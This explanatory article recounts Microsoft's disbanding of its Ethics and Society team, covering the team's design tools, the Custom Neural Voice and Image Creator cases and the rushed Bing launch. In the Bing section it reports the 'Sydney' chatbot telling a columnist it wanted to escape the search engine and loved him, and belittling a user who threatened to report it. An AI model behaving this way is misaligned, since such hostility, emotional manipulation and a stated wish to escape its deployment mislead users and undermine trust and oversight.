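# Microsoft's elimination of its Ethics and Society team in March 2023

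## What was the Ethics and Society team, and how did it differ from Microsoft's other responsible AI groups?

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team, about seven people. The team was part of the company's AI engineering organisation and helped product teams foresee and reduce the harm their products might do. Platformer, a newsletter about the technology industry, reported the layoffs on 13 March in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A few weeks earlier Microsoft had relaunched its search engine, Bing, with technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

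After eliminating the Ethics and Society team, Microsoft still had three groups working on responsible AI, according to Platformer. Responsible AI is the industry's name for efforts to make AI systems safe, fair and accountable to the people they affect. The remaining groups' duties are easy to confuse with those of the eliminated team, and how much Microsoft lost depends on what that team did that nobody else was doing.

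### Origins, people and place

The team began as a condition Mira Lane set for taking a new role at Microsoft. Lane had studied mathematics and computer science and had worked as a developer, program manager and designer. She took a three-month sabbatical to make video art and returned to Microsoft uneasy about where technology was going. In TWIML AI's *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane* (2019), part of a podcast series sponsored by Microsoft, she recalled asking around the company for a role in AI. The AI and Research group was looking for a design manager to help turn research into products. Lane agreed, but told the group "I'm demanding that we have an ethics component to this work". New techniques were by then moving quickly from the laboratory to the market, and she thought somebody should make a formal practice of asking what they might do to people.

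Lane gave a slightly different version to Nicole Halmi of the education charity AI4ALL. According to Halmi's account in *Role Models in AI*, Lane had written an internal paper on technology and artists and sent it to several vice presidents. One of them was starting a new business group and offered her its design team. She accepted on the condition that the job also include an ethics group. The two versions, both of which come from Lane, differ on who approached whom but agree on that condition.

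The team probably began its work in 2017 and took its later name and shape in the spring of 2018. Lane joined Ethics and Society in 2017, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Arathi Sethumadhavan, who led the team's user research, said in PolicyViz's *Episode #185*, a 2020 podcast interview, that the team had existed in its "current state" since about April 2018. Before then, she said, her manager had led a similar team called Biz AI and Ethics. Lane was director of design and ethics in AI for Business when she spoke to Halmi, which fits that account.

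The sources are less clear about who led the team at the end and do not establish whether Lane still led it in 2022. She was the team's partner director in February 2019, and GeekWire described that as her most recent post when she moved to Google after 18 years at Microsoft. This suggests that she stayed until late in the team's life, but GeekWire does not say when she left, and Platformer's account of the team's last months does not mention her.

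The team's size is better documented. Platformer, relying largely on current and former employees, put the peak at roughly 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Sethumadhavan, who was a manager on the team that year, also said "about 30 or so" at the time, and listed user researchers, designers, project managers and engineers, but not philosophers. She called the mix deliberate. The team did not expect engineers or data scientists to interview people whom a product might hurt, since that takes a different skill. Her researchers did the interviews, along with opinion surveys, and recruited people whom product teams tend to forget, such as those with speech or visual impairments.

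All of these people worked in engineering. Lane said in 2019 that her group was part of an organisation that handled Microsoft's speech, language and vision technologies. A year later, Sethumadhavan said it was part of the Cloud + AI business. It was a central team, one specialist group that served many product teams, and it was tiny for a company with more than 145,000 employees. Lane told TWIML AI that if ethical questions did not spread to every engineer, the company would end up with "small pockets of us" talking about them.

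### The six principles and the groups around them

The team had to apply the six AI principles that Microsoft adopted in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Under these principles, an AI system should not treat people worse because of who they are, and it should work as intended without endangering anyone. It should protect personal data and serve people of all backgrounds and abilities. People should be able to understand what it does and where it fails, and somebody should answer for the results. A designer who agrees with these principles may still not know what to change in a product.

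Several groups at Microsoft, founded at different times, contributed to the principles. The oldest is the Aether Committee, an internal advisory body of researchers, engineers and specialists in law and policy. Its chair, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, founded it with the company's president, Brad Smith, in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website. Microsoft elsewhere gives the founding date as 2017, which Horvitz's page treats as the committee's first year. Aether helped develop the principles and set up working groups of experts on particular problems. It also devised the Sensitive Uses review for AI applications that could seriously injure someone, damage a person's legal position or life chances, or infringe human rights.

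In 2019 Aether helped form the Office of Responsible AI, now under Natasha Crampton, who had been Aether's chief counsel. The office took over the Sensitive Uses review and, with Aether's experts, wrote the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook. The Standard breaks each principle into goals and actions that teams must follow when they build or deploy AI. Microsoft published the second version in 2022. With the office running rules and reviews, Aether went back to advising, mostly on new risks.

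The Responsible AI Council sits above both. Crampton wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* in May 2023 that Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chair the council, which brings together people from Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and the business units that have to carry out the policies. Its task is to oversee the whole effort. Crampton does not say when it first met.

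*4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech* (2021), by Brian Green of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University and Daniel Lim of the World Economic Forum, summarises *Responsible Use of Technology*, a case study of Microsoft that the Forum produced with the Markkula Center the same year. The article explains that Microsoft organised its responsible AI work on a hub-and-spoke model that it already used for privacy, security and accessibility. The hub consisted of Aether, the Office of Responsible AI, and RAISE (Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering), a group that helped engineers adopt responsible AI tools and systems. The spokes were Responsible AI Champs, employees throughout the company who advised the colleagues around them.

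The summary does not list Ethics and Society in the hub or among the spokes, but it does mention the team's work. Green and Lim praise Judgment Call, a card game the team designed, and cite Custom Neural Voice, a synthetic speech product that Sethumadhavan's team had worked on, as an example of responsible design. The omission may mean little, since a short article has to leave things out, but it is consistent with the other evidence that the team worked alongside the formal governance structure rather than within it.

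### From principle to product

A former employee told Platformer that people would look at the principles coming from the Office of Responsible AI and say "I don't know how this applies". The team's job was to show them how, and to write rules for areas that had none. The former employee is unnamed and was obviously attached to the team, but Lane had said much the same in public four years earlier, when nobody's job was in question. She said a company needs a corporate body such as Aether to set values and guidelines, and a group in engineering to try them on real products and report back on where they worked, where they failed and what nobody had thought of. In her view, a corporate body risked turning into "PR speak" without the engineering group, which would itself produce only scattered fixes that did not add up to the company's principles if it worked alone.

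Most of the team's projects were confidential, but Lane could discuss one, a meeting-room device that recognises who is present and transcribes what they say. As a manager, she liked the idea. Her researchers then interviewed people about it, looking separately at groups it might affect differently. They found, as earlier research had led them to expect, that people behave differently when a device is monitoring a meeting, and that the effect is larger for women, minorities and junior staff. Some people may talk less. The team took these findings to the product's designers and asked how to put privacy first and let users choose whether to take part. While the engineers kept building, the team worked alongside them to develop alternative designs, options "A, B, C, D, and E", which the engineers could combine as they liked.

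A rulebook or a review committee probably could not have done that job. The Sensitive Uses criteria cover injury, lost rights and lost opportunities. A reviewer might well have raised privacy, but it took interviews to find a subtler harm, such as a junior colleague going quiet in a meeting.

The groups' work overlapped, though. Aether also examined particular products. In what it calls Laser studies, experts from across the company spend weeks or months on one emerging technology. *Aether Committee* records that they studied GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4 before release and gave guidance to the product teams. If the former employee is right that Ethics and Society made rules where none existed, it sometimes did the Office of Responsible AI's kind of work. Ethics and Society was therefore never Microsoft's only link between principles and products. It specialised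 in design and user research, working with product teams while their products were still being developed.

### What power the team had

Lane and Sethumadhavan describe a team that relied on persuasion, and none of these sources describes it as having a veto over launches. Lane told TWIML AI that her group gave product teams recommendations backed by evidence and wanted evidence from anyone who disagreed. She added that some teams "maybe don't enjoy being with us sometimes". The blurb for a later podcast, EqualAI's *Mira Lane (Microsoft): Can compassion lead to better AI?*, describes the aim as changing how people see responsible AI, from a tax to something that adds value.

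Sethumadhavan's methods were similar. When the host of PolicyViz asked how she convinced developers, she said the data helped immensely and most people meant well. Her team also had product staff meet the people their work would affect. Before any of this, the team had a "formal handshake" with the product team's leaders. She said it was very difficult to get anything done without their support.

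Persuasion could have a substantial effect on a product. Custom Neural Voice needed only 500 to 1,000 recorded utterances to imitate a person's voice, and could then produce sentences the person had never spoken. By Sethumadhavan's account, the work on it led Microsoft to vet the businesses that wanted the service instead of selling it to anyone. After the team consulted voice actors, whose livelihoods were at stake, Microsoft's terms and conditions came to include guidelines on how customers must be open with them. The team also advised against using a highly realistic voice in some settings, such as emergency lines, where callers might think the machine was more capable than it was. These measures placed real limits on a commercial product, but Sethumadhavan says "we" throughout, so it is impossible to tell what her team decided and what it proposed for others to accept. Vetting buyers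 is also different from being able to stop Microsoft from releasing the service.

Both women were speaking as Microsoft employees, so they could be expected to emphasize cooperation over conflict. But neither mentioned a veto, which would have been good publicity for a company that wanted to look responsible.

The closest thing Microsoft had to a formal power to block AI applications was outside Ethics and Society, in a review process run first by Aether and from 2019 by the Office of Responsible AI. Applications that met the Sensitive Uses criteria went to a review committee before deployment, which could lead to "potential gating". *Aether Committee* reports that Aether's reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customer engagements and restrict others. The office was also responsible for the Standard, which teams had to follow. Ethics and Society could get more involved in a product's design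 than either group usually did, but only if the product's leaders had agreed to work with it.

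## How did the team help product designers foresee harm?

The Ethics and Society team had no known veto over launches, so it needed designers and engineers to notice problems themselves while there was still time to change the product. Lane wanted employees to make a habit of talking about harm. She told TWIML AI that those who presented a technology at all-hands meetings also had to show its "dark side". To help designers discuss a system's behaviour with its engineers, her group ran two-day workshops on how neural networks work, in which the designers acted one out.

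The team also turned some of its methods into exercises for anyone who builds technology. Lane introduced the first three as a toolkit in *Responsible innovation*, an article on Microsoft's design website. Judgment Call is a card game, Harms Modeling is a procedure for listing and ranking harms, and Community Jury is a meeting between product makers and people their product would affect. Lane said her aim was to exercise "moral imagination", which she compared to a muscle that takes time to build.

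### Judgment Call

A round starts with a real or invented product. The players list its stakeholders, the people it could affect. Direct stakeholders use the product, indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it, and excluded stakeholders are people the design leaves out. Each player then draws three cards, which give a stakeholder, one of Microsoft's AI principles and a star rating. UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, an entry in an online collection of ethics methods, adds a fourth card that depends on a wild card from the start of the game. Each player writes the review their stakeholder would leave, based on the principle and star rating they drew. Finally, the players share and discuss their reviews and apply what they have learned to their work.

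Lane gave TWIML AI an example of a round. The product was a voice recognition system, the stakeholder was a woman in a car, and the rating was one star. Lane imagined the woman complaining that she had to yell a lot and the system still did not recognise her. Lane did not mention a principle card, but fairness would fit, since the system works worse for women than for men.

In the discussion, the players would ask why. Lane said developers had not tuned most of these systems for a diverse range of speakers, so the training recordings are the obvious place to look. The product team could measure accuracy separately for women and men, and collect more recordings of women if it found a gap. Lane wanted teams to track such problems until they had fixed them. Her group was also starting to build data sheets into Microsoft's data collection. A data sheet records what a dataset contains and how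 it was collected, so an engineer could check whose voices are in it before using it for training.

Other cards would have led the same players to consider different outcomes. A passenger with a privacy card might complain that the car had recorded a private conversation. With a five-star rating, the player would have to work out what the system must do to please the woman it had failed.

*Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019), the conference paper that presented the game, combined two existing methods, value sensitive design and design fiction. In value sensitive design, designers ask from the start whom a technology will affect, what those people value, and how it could help or hurt them. The game's list of stakeholders comes from this approach. Design fiction uses invented stories or objects to explore what a technology might lead to. In Judgment Call, the invented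 object is the review.

The fiction also makes criticism easier to voice. In *Power and Play*, a later study of another ethics game, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) quote the 2019 paper's main finding that holding a serious conversation as a game makes room for difficult or uncomfortable subjects, and that the fiction deflects blame. An engineer can discuss a bad review from an imaginary driver without having to defend past decisions. But the finding is about conversations, and a good conversation may not change the product. It is also hard to judge how well a piece of fiction has worked because, as Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum note in *Evaluating Design Fiction*, nobody has settled the criteria for good or bad design fiction.

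When Microsoft launched the toolkit, it said the game was not meant to replace user research. Lane's example shows why. She could write the driver's review because she already knew that voice systems often failed women. Players unaware of this could draw the same cards and write about something else.

### Harms Modeling and Community Jury

Harms Modeling is a more systematic way of asking similar questions. Colleagues may think they agree about harm and later find they meant different things by it, so the team developed a shared list of harms, drawing on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

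The procedure in Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* also begins with stakeholders. They can include bystanders, future generations and even places, such as historic buildings or sacred sites. Children, older adults, ethnic minorities and other groups who often suffer disproportionately have a category of their own. The product team then writes sentences describing how each stakeholder might come to harm, using templates for four situations:

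- The product does what its makers intended and still hurts someone.
- Somebody uses it for a purpose its makers did not intend.
- It fails.
- A malicious person abuses it.

For Lane's car, the template for failure might read, "If voice recognition failed when used for phone calls, then a woman driver could experience distress."

Next, the product team sorts the harms into types and rates each one for severity (how badly it hurts people), scale (how many people), probability (how likely it is) and frequency (how often it happens). These ratings lead to an overall judgment of low, moderate or high potential for harm. Microsoft published a sample assessment with the following results:

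| Area of harm | High potential | Moderate potential | Low potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injury | Emotional or psychological distress | None | Physical damage, including to infrastructure |
| Being denied important services | None | None | Lost opportunities; economic loss |
| Human rights | Loss of privacy | Loss of dignity | Loss of liberty; environmental impact |
| Society and democracy | Manipulation | Social detriment | None |

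The purpose is to decide which harms to deal with first. Lane called the exercise more of an art than a science. The ratings are qualitative, so two groups could score the same product differently.

She compared it to threat modelling, a standard part of software development in which engineers map where an attacker could break into a system. She made the comparison partly in the hope that Harms Modeling would become just as routine. Unlike threat modelling, Harms Modeling also covers products that hurt people while working as planned.

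At least one outside body, C2PA, has adapted the framework to assess its own work, alongside a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR. C2PA develops technical standards for showing where digital content comes from. Microsoft is a founding member, so C2PA's choice of framework was not entirely independent.

Both exercises depend on what product makers can imagine, which Lane acknowledged is limited by their own experience. Her answer was Community Jury, an adaptation of the citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear from experts and deliberate. The jurors should reflect the variety of people the technology will serve, including differences in age, race, disability and introversion. Engineers, designers and project managers attend and answer the jurors' questions, which does not usually happen in a focus group. A neutral moderator runs the discussion. Lane recommended at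 least one and a half to three hours, which gives jurors time to absorb unfamiliar information and work out solutions with the product team.

It is unclear how often anyone has held such a jury. The entry for it in the OECD's *Responsible innovation toolkit* lists no use cases. The toolkit is part of an international catalogue of AI tools, which the compilers do not vet.

Microsoft has since dropped two of the three exercises from the toolkit's page for developers, *Responsible innovation*, in its technical documentation. The page still described all three in October 2024, more than a year and a half after the team's end. By July 2025 Microsoft had rewritten it around "responsible engineering" in Azure, its cloud service, and kept only Harms Modeling, now as an "informal framework". It had not brought the others back by May 2026. Harms Modeling is the only one of the three that a developer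 can, if necessary, complete alone. Microsoft also applies some of the same thinking in its guide to impact assessments, a more formal process, by instructing teams to list stakeholders and the benefits and harms they might experience.

### The Custom Neural Voice case

The fullest account of the team's influence on a product concerns Custom Neural Voice, the synthetic speech service. Sharon Lo, a product manager on the team, told Brown Alumni Magazine what it was like to approach a product team months into its work and propose that everybody "brainstorm all the bad things your technology can do to harm people".

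Lo's team worried that people would use this service to spread misinformation, and that realistic copies might make listeners doubt real human speech. The team used its harms framework to identify the groups most likely to suffer, directly or indirectly, and talked with voice actors as part of that process. Microsoft vetted customers, set disclosure guidelines, and required customers to verify that they had the actors' written, informed consent.

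One company asked to use the service to recreate the voices of dead people. Lo's team decided against it. The dead could not have known that anyone would be able to recreate their voices, so they had not clearly consented.

Brown Alumni Magazine attributes the decision to Lo's team, which suggests that the team did more than persuade and had a real say over who could use the service. But the magazine relied on Lo's account and does not report whether anyone more senior had to approve the refusal. The team was also applying an access policy that Microsoft had already adopted.

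Microsoft added technical checks in 2021, when it made the service generally available for commercial use in more regions. According to Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, the voice actor had to record a statement acknowledging that the customer was making a synthetic voice. Software compared that recording with the training recordings to confirm that they came from the same person. Customers still had to apply to use the service. One of them, the telecoms company AT&T, had an approved Bugs Bunny actor record about 2,000 phrases so that the character could talk to visitors in a Dallas shop.

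It is hard to establish how much of this was due to the team. Eric Boyd, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the AI platform, credited studies and talks with ethicists and the voice acting industry. The company's article quotes Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI for the group that made the product, and does not mention Ethics and Society.

The restrictions have outlasted the team, and Microsoft has tightened them. In June 2022 it announced stricter limits on which customers could use synthetic voices and for what (Klie, 2022, *Microsoft Reins in Its Voice Capabilities*). As of May 2026, only customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team are eligible for Custom Neural Voice, according to a moderator's reply on Microsoft's support forum (Amrutha M, 2026, *Custom Avatar*). They have to register, and may use it only for purposes that Microsoft has approved. Microsoft also requires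 a spoken statement from the person whose voice the customer wants to copy. Voice cloning with a newer speech model requires the same access review and a recorded consent statement, according to Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*.

Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers, last revised in April 2025, bans impersonating anyone without explicit and valid consent. It also bans simulating politicians' voices, even with their consent, and requires customers to disclose that a voice is synthetic. The code does not mention the dead, but the spoken statement would rule out most requests like the one Lo's team refused, because someone who died without recording one cannot do so now. A person who made the recording before dying would be a harder case. Microsoft says it wrote the code partly to fit new regulations such as the EU's AI Act, so it now has legal reasons for such rules in addition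 to the team's ethical ones.

### Can a game change a product?

Widder and colleagues studied what makes people feel free, or unable, to criticise AI projects at work. They recruited 16 people from four groups whose members already discussed AI ethics with one another. Two were teams at an American technology multinational, one was a team at a European streaming company, and the fourth was a group of activists who raise awareness of policing and prison technology in their city. One of the American teams gave ethical guidance on its company's products, much as Ethics and Society did.

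Companies rarely let outsiders watch sensitive meetings, so the researchers had each team play a game called *What Could Go Wrong?* for 90 minutes. They chose it partly because its materials were easy to obtain and adapt. Players draw a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, pair it with a card such as "blind user", "random crashes" or "locusts", and discuss what might go wrong. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed all but one of the players about how the conversation differed from their usual ones.

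The company employees said they had little room for criticism in their ordinary work. Engineers sometimes dismissed a worry as an edge case, and discussions moved quickly to technical fixes. One woman had heard that she was "too negative" and was trying to hold back her disagreements. Another would not have brought up worker exploitation in front of managers. The game made it easier to raise some concerns. One man told his teammates for the first time that a robot he had worked on had killed its operator, although they often discussed safety together.

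But players felt free to talk largely because nothing depended on what they said. A member of the ethics guidance team had seen the same thing in training sessions, where people discussed hypothetical cases openly but became defensive when the subject turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues concluded that games are unlikely to change products directly, but thought a game might help more slowly, by showing people which colleagues share their concerns and might act with them later.

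This was a small study. Each team played once, nobody followed a product through to release, and the researchers caution against applying the results to other settings without further work. The study is more credible because one of its authors, Nikolas Martelaro, had co-designed the game and had little reason to play down its effects.

Judgment Call probably faces the same difficulty. If a team plays it about an invented product, people may speak freely, but someone still has to apply the lesson to a real one. When the game is about the team's own product, a review can lead directly to a change, but people are likely to become defensive again. Writing as a stakeholder may help a little, because the complaint then comes from an imaginary customer rather than a junior colleague.

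The principle cards may also narrow the discussion. Widder and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that ethics guidelines can make concerns they omit seem illegitimate, and can lead people to discuss how to build a system rather than whether to build it. For example, a player can easily use the fairness card to object that a voice system ignores women, but would find it harder to match a card to the concern that a synthetic voice will put actors out of work.

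Lists can also protect employees who raise concerns. In a study by Madaio and colleagues, cited by Widder and colleagues, some employees feared that pressing fairness issues would hurt their careers or get them labelled troublemakers, and a checklist could make those issues legitimate to raise. Harms Modeling might do the same for the actors' concerns, because its list includes economic loss. With Custom Neural Voice, though, the team asked the actors what they might object to rather than leaving product staff to imagine it.

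## How and why was the team cut while Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into Bing?

By 2022 the Ethics and Society team was looking for risks in OpenAI's models, which Microsoft was putting into its products. One of those models threatened artists much as Custom Neural Voice had threatened voice actors. That October Microsoft moved most of the team's members to other groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest.

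Platformer's account of these events drew on a recording of one meeting and an internal memo, but otherwise relied mostly on unnamed current and former employees. Microsoft gave its side in statements to journalists and in a blog post.

### Warnings about a chatbot and an image generator

Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's vice president for search and AI, said that OpenAI showed Microsoft its next GPT model in the summer of 2022, and that Microsoft was impressed and decided to combine it with Bing. His account appears in Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*.

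Some employees wrote warnings that year about the technology behind a planned chatbot, Nico Grant and Karen Weise of The New York Times reported in April 2023 in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*. The employees feared that it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and erode the facts on which a modern society depends. The article drew on internal documents and on current and former employees, but it described those who wrote the warnings only as ethicists and other employees, so it is unclear how many belonged to Ethics and Society.

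In 2022, the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn written prompts into pictures. According to excerpts published by Platformer, tests had shown that a prompt needed only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, to produce images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Someone who might have paid a living painter could instead type the painter's name and get a similar picture for free.

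The team made much of its case in commercial terms, which was sensible because it depended on persuasion. It warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand, and that the risk was serious enough for the company to act before complaints arose. The team also raised ethical objections in the memo. OpenAI had changed its terms that year to give users full ownership of the images they made, which the team called "ethically suspect" if the system was reproducing somebody else's work. The team also thought that few artists had agreed to have AI systems trained on their work, and that many did not know how easily such a system could produce variations on it.

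The memo's main proposals were to block prompts containing the names of living artists, or to create a marketplace where searching for an artist's name would bring up that artist's own work for sale. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither. Microsoft said that it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but Platformer does not report what it changed.

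Microsoft released Image Creator in October 2022. In *Our commitment to making the new Image Creator from Microsoft Bing fun*, Microsoft vice president Liat Ben-Zur described the release as a limited preview in select markets. On 21 March 2023, two weeks after telling the team it was being eliminated, Microsoft added the tool to Bing's chat feature. Microsoft said in *Create images with your words* (2023) that it was working with OpenAI to curb misuse.

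Microsoft later adopted a weaker version of the first remedy. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* quotes an early policy that let living artists report their names to Microsoft "for limiting the creation of images associated with their names". A later version, in Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* about the tool, extends the offer to celebrities and organisations, who can apply through an online form. Another version of Microsoft's page, which names a newer image model, omits the passage on safeguards, so it is unclear whether the offer still stands.

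A block on all living artists' names would have protected artists who had never heard of Image Creator. Under the request system, artists must learn about the tool and ask Microsoft to act, and Microsoft then promises only to limit the images. The team had warned that many artists did not understand what image generators could do, and those artists are the least likely to make a request.

### The October 2022 reorganisation

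Microsoft reduced the team to about seven people in the same month that Image Creator came out. The team had peaked at roughly 30 two years earlier, but Platformer does not give its size just before the reorganisation, so the number who moved is unknown. Platformer reported that most members transferred to other jobs at Microsoft, and the Times, citing people familiar with the team, also reported that most had gone to other groups.

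John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, explained the change in a meeting with the team, and Platformer obtained the audio. Montgomery said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's latest models, and the ones that would follow, and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". Because of this, he said, much of the team would move elsewhere in the organisation.

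One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider. The employee accepted that business issues were involved, but said the team had always cared about Microsoft's effects on society and that the negative ones were significant. Montgomery answered, "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," because the pressures had not changed. He added that the employees did not have his view of the situation and could probably be thankful for that.

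When others asked about the team's future, he told them it was "evolving", not going away. More effort would go into individual product teams, and the "central hub" would hand over some of its abilities and responsibilities.

The recording is good evidence of why Montgomery broke up the team, since he was talking to the people affected and not to the press. It is weaker evidence about Scott and Nadella, because Montgomery was describing their wishes second-hand. In the passages Platformer published, he does not say that either of them ordered the change or complained that the team was slowing products down. Specialists who move into product teams can also keep doing ethics work. The recording does show that an executive responsible for the team gave speed as a reason for dispersing it.

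Montgomery seems to have kept reassuring those who stayed. The Times reported that he emailed them in December to say their work was still vital and more teams would need their help. It also reported that the remaining members joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it hurried to launch the chatbot. But some of those who remained told Platformer that with so few people, they found it hard to carry out their ambitious plans.

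### The Bing launch

Competition was intense by then. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, published before the new Bing appeared, reported that Google had declared a "code red" to ship AI products more aggressively. Large companies had been cautious partly because they had more to lose than start-ups. Microsoft had learned this in 2016, when users quickly prompted its Twitter chatbot, Tay, into making racist statements.

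Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, according to Platformer. Nadella said "The race starts today" when the company presented the new Bing to about 100 journalists and analysts on 7 February 2023, Semafor reported from the event.

Within days, users were publishing disturbing conversations. In the best known, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2023) said the company expected the system to make mistakes during the preview and needed users' feedback to improve it. Microsoft also found that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or push it away from its intended tone, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned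 in the first seven days*, so it limited users to five turns (a question and its answer) per session and 50 per day. Most users found what they wanted within five turns, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*.

Scott told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but Microsoft may have had a warning from a user eleven weeks before the launch. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude, and that when he threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen to him.

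Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. It had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, and said the lessons had helped with the new version. It did not comment on Gupta's exchange, and Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic. If they were, Microsoft had a chance to learn of the problem before it launched the new Bing in February, though Scott may still have been right about the lab, because Gupta was using a public test.

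There is no evidence that Ethics and Society saw Gupta's complaint, or that a larger team would have prevented the February failures. The layoff cannot have caused those failures, because the team's remaining members still worked at Microsoft at the time. Others were also responsible for Bing's safety. Microsoft says in *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) that it had adopted methods to identify, measure and reduce potential harms before release.

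After the launch, the team wrote down its remaining concerns, according to the Times. Its members thought that users could become too dependent on the chatbot, be misled by its wrong answers, or mistake it for a human because it called itself "I" and used emojis. Unlike the hostile messages, these problems could arise in a short, polite conversation, so limiting the number of turns would not have solved them.

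### The layoff and the first reports

On 6 March 2023, four weeks after the launch, the remaining members joined a video call at 11:30 a.m. Pacific time for what their invitation called a "business critical update" from Montgomery. They learned on the call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. Platformer reported this a week later. Its account of the call appears to come from employees, as it does not mention a recording. Platformer did not report what reason Montgomery gave.

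One employee told Platformer that the decision left a gap in the overall design of AI products and exposed the business and people to risk. Members of the team said they had generally tried to support product development. They thought Microsoft's leaders had lost interest in the team's long-term thinking once the company focused on shipping AI tools faster than its rivals. Having just lost their jobs or colleagues could have affected their judgment, but what they said about speed matches what Montgomery said on the recording.

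Microsoft told Platformer that it had spent six years adding people to its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its AI principles into practice. It thanked the Ethics and Society team for its "trailblazing work" but did not mention speed. A spokesperson was a little more direct in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), saying that Microsoft's growing investment in this work had at times "meant adjusting team structures to be more effective".

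Several errors have crept into accounts of these events:

- Microsoft did not dismiss all 30 or so people. It transferred most members to other groups in October 2022 and laid off about seven in March 2023.
- The call on 6 March was on Microsoft Teams. Platformer first called it a Zoom call and then corrected its article.
- Microsoft did not close the Office of Responsible AI, which writes and governs its company-wide rules. The spokesperson told Meyer that the office had grown in scale and scope.
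- The layoff did not take place in January, the date given in Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*. January was when Nadella announced job cuts across the company.

*AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (Mackie, 2023) makes a subtler mistake by attributing the team's elimination largely to pressure from Nadella and Scott. Montgomery described that pressure when explaining the October reorganisation, and he said in the same meeting that the team would survive. The pressure may well have contributed to the March decision too, but the recording is not evidence that it did.

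### Three explanations

Nadella had announced on 18 January that Microsoft would eliminate 10,000 jobs, less than 5 percent of its workforce, by the end of March. He explained that customers were watching their spending and that parts of the world were in recession or expecting one. Nadella (2023), in *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*, also told employees that Microsoft would keep hiring in "key strategic areas" and described AI as the next major wave of computing. Platformer counted the team's layoff among the 10,000.

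Natasha Crampton, the head of the Office of Responsible AI, gave Microsoft's fullest explanation in a post on the company's blog on 1 May. She wrote that in 2022 Microsoft had invested in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which business customers use OpenAI's models, and had moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams to add specialist expertise. It then made "the hard decision to wind down the remainder", which affected seven people. She said Microsoft's experience of which structures worked best had guided the decision. Elsewhere in the post she argued that a single team or discipline could not have met the company's goals for responsible AI.

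| Explanation | Who gave it | What it helps explain | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Montgomery, on the recording; unnamed employees | Why Microsoft broke up most of the team in October 2022 | Whether the same pressure led to the layoff in March |
| Company-wide job cuts | Nadella, in his January memo; Platformer, which linked the layoff to them | Why the layoff came in early 2023 | Why Microsoft chose these seven jobs |
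| A better structure | Crampton, in May 2023; Montgomery, on the recording | Why former members went into other teams | Why the last seven did not go with them |

Montgomery gave both speed and structure as reasons in the same meeting, and the two are compatible. An executive in a hurry to ship products could reasonably want specialists to sit with the people building them. The recording also supports part of Crampton's case, because Montgomery talked about moving the work into product teams about half a year before Crampton did. Microsoft therefore did not invent that reason in response to bad publicity.

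Crampton's and Montgomery's accounts conflict over how much speed mattered. Crampton does not mention it, but Montgomery told the team that pressure to move quickly was why he would not reconsider. His words deserve more weight on the October reorganisation because he spoke at the time and was not addressing the public, whereas Crampton wrote after weeks of critical coverage. She also worked outside the engineering organisation that housed the team, reporting to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and she does not say who made the decision or what part she had in it.

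Less evidence is available about the March decision. Its timing fits Microsoft's job cuts, but cutting seven salaries would have saved very little, and Nadella had promised to put people and money into AI. The team belonged to the AI organisation and was working on the company's most important AI launch. Somebody at Microsoft must still have decided that its work was not a priority worth protecting, or that other people could do it.

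Crampton's explanation implies that other people could. But if Microsoft valued the specialists' skills enough to place most of them in other teams, it could presumably have offered the last seven similar jobs. Perhaps it had no suitable openings, or the job cuts ruled out further transfers. Neither Crampton nor Microsoft's spokespeople said whether either was the case. Most plausibly, the rush to release OpenAI's models and a preference for embedded specialists broke up the team in October, and the company-wide cuts then made it easy to remove a group already too small to do much of its old job.

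## Did the cut weaken responsible AI work at Microsoft?

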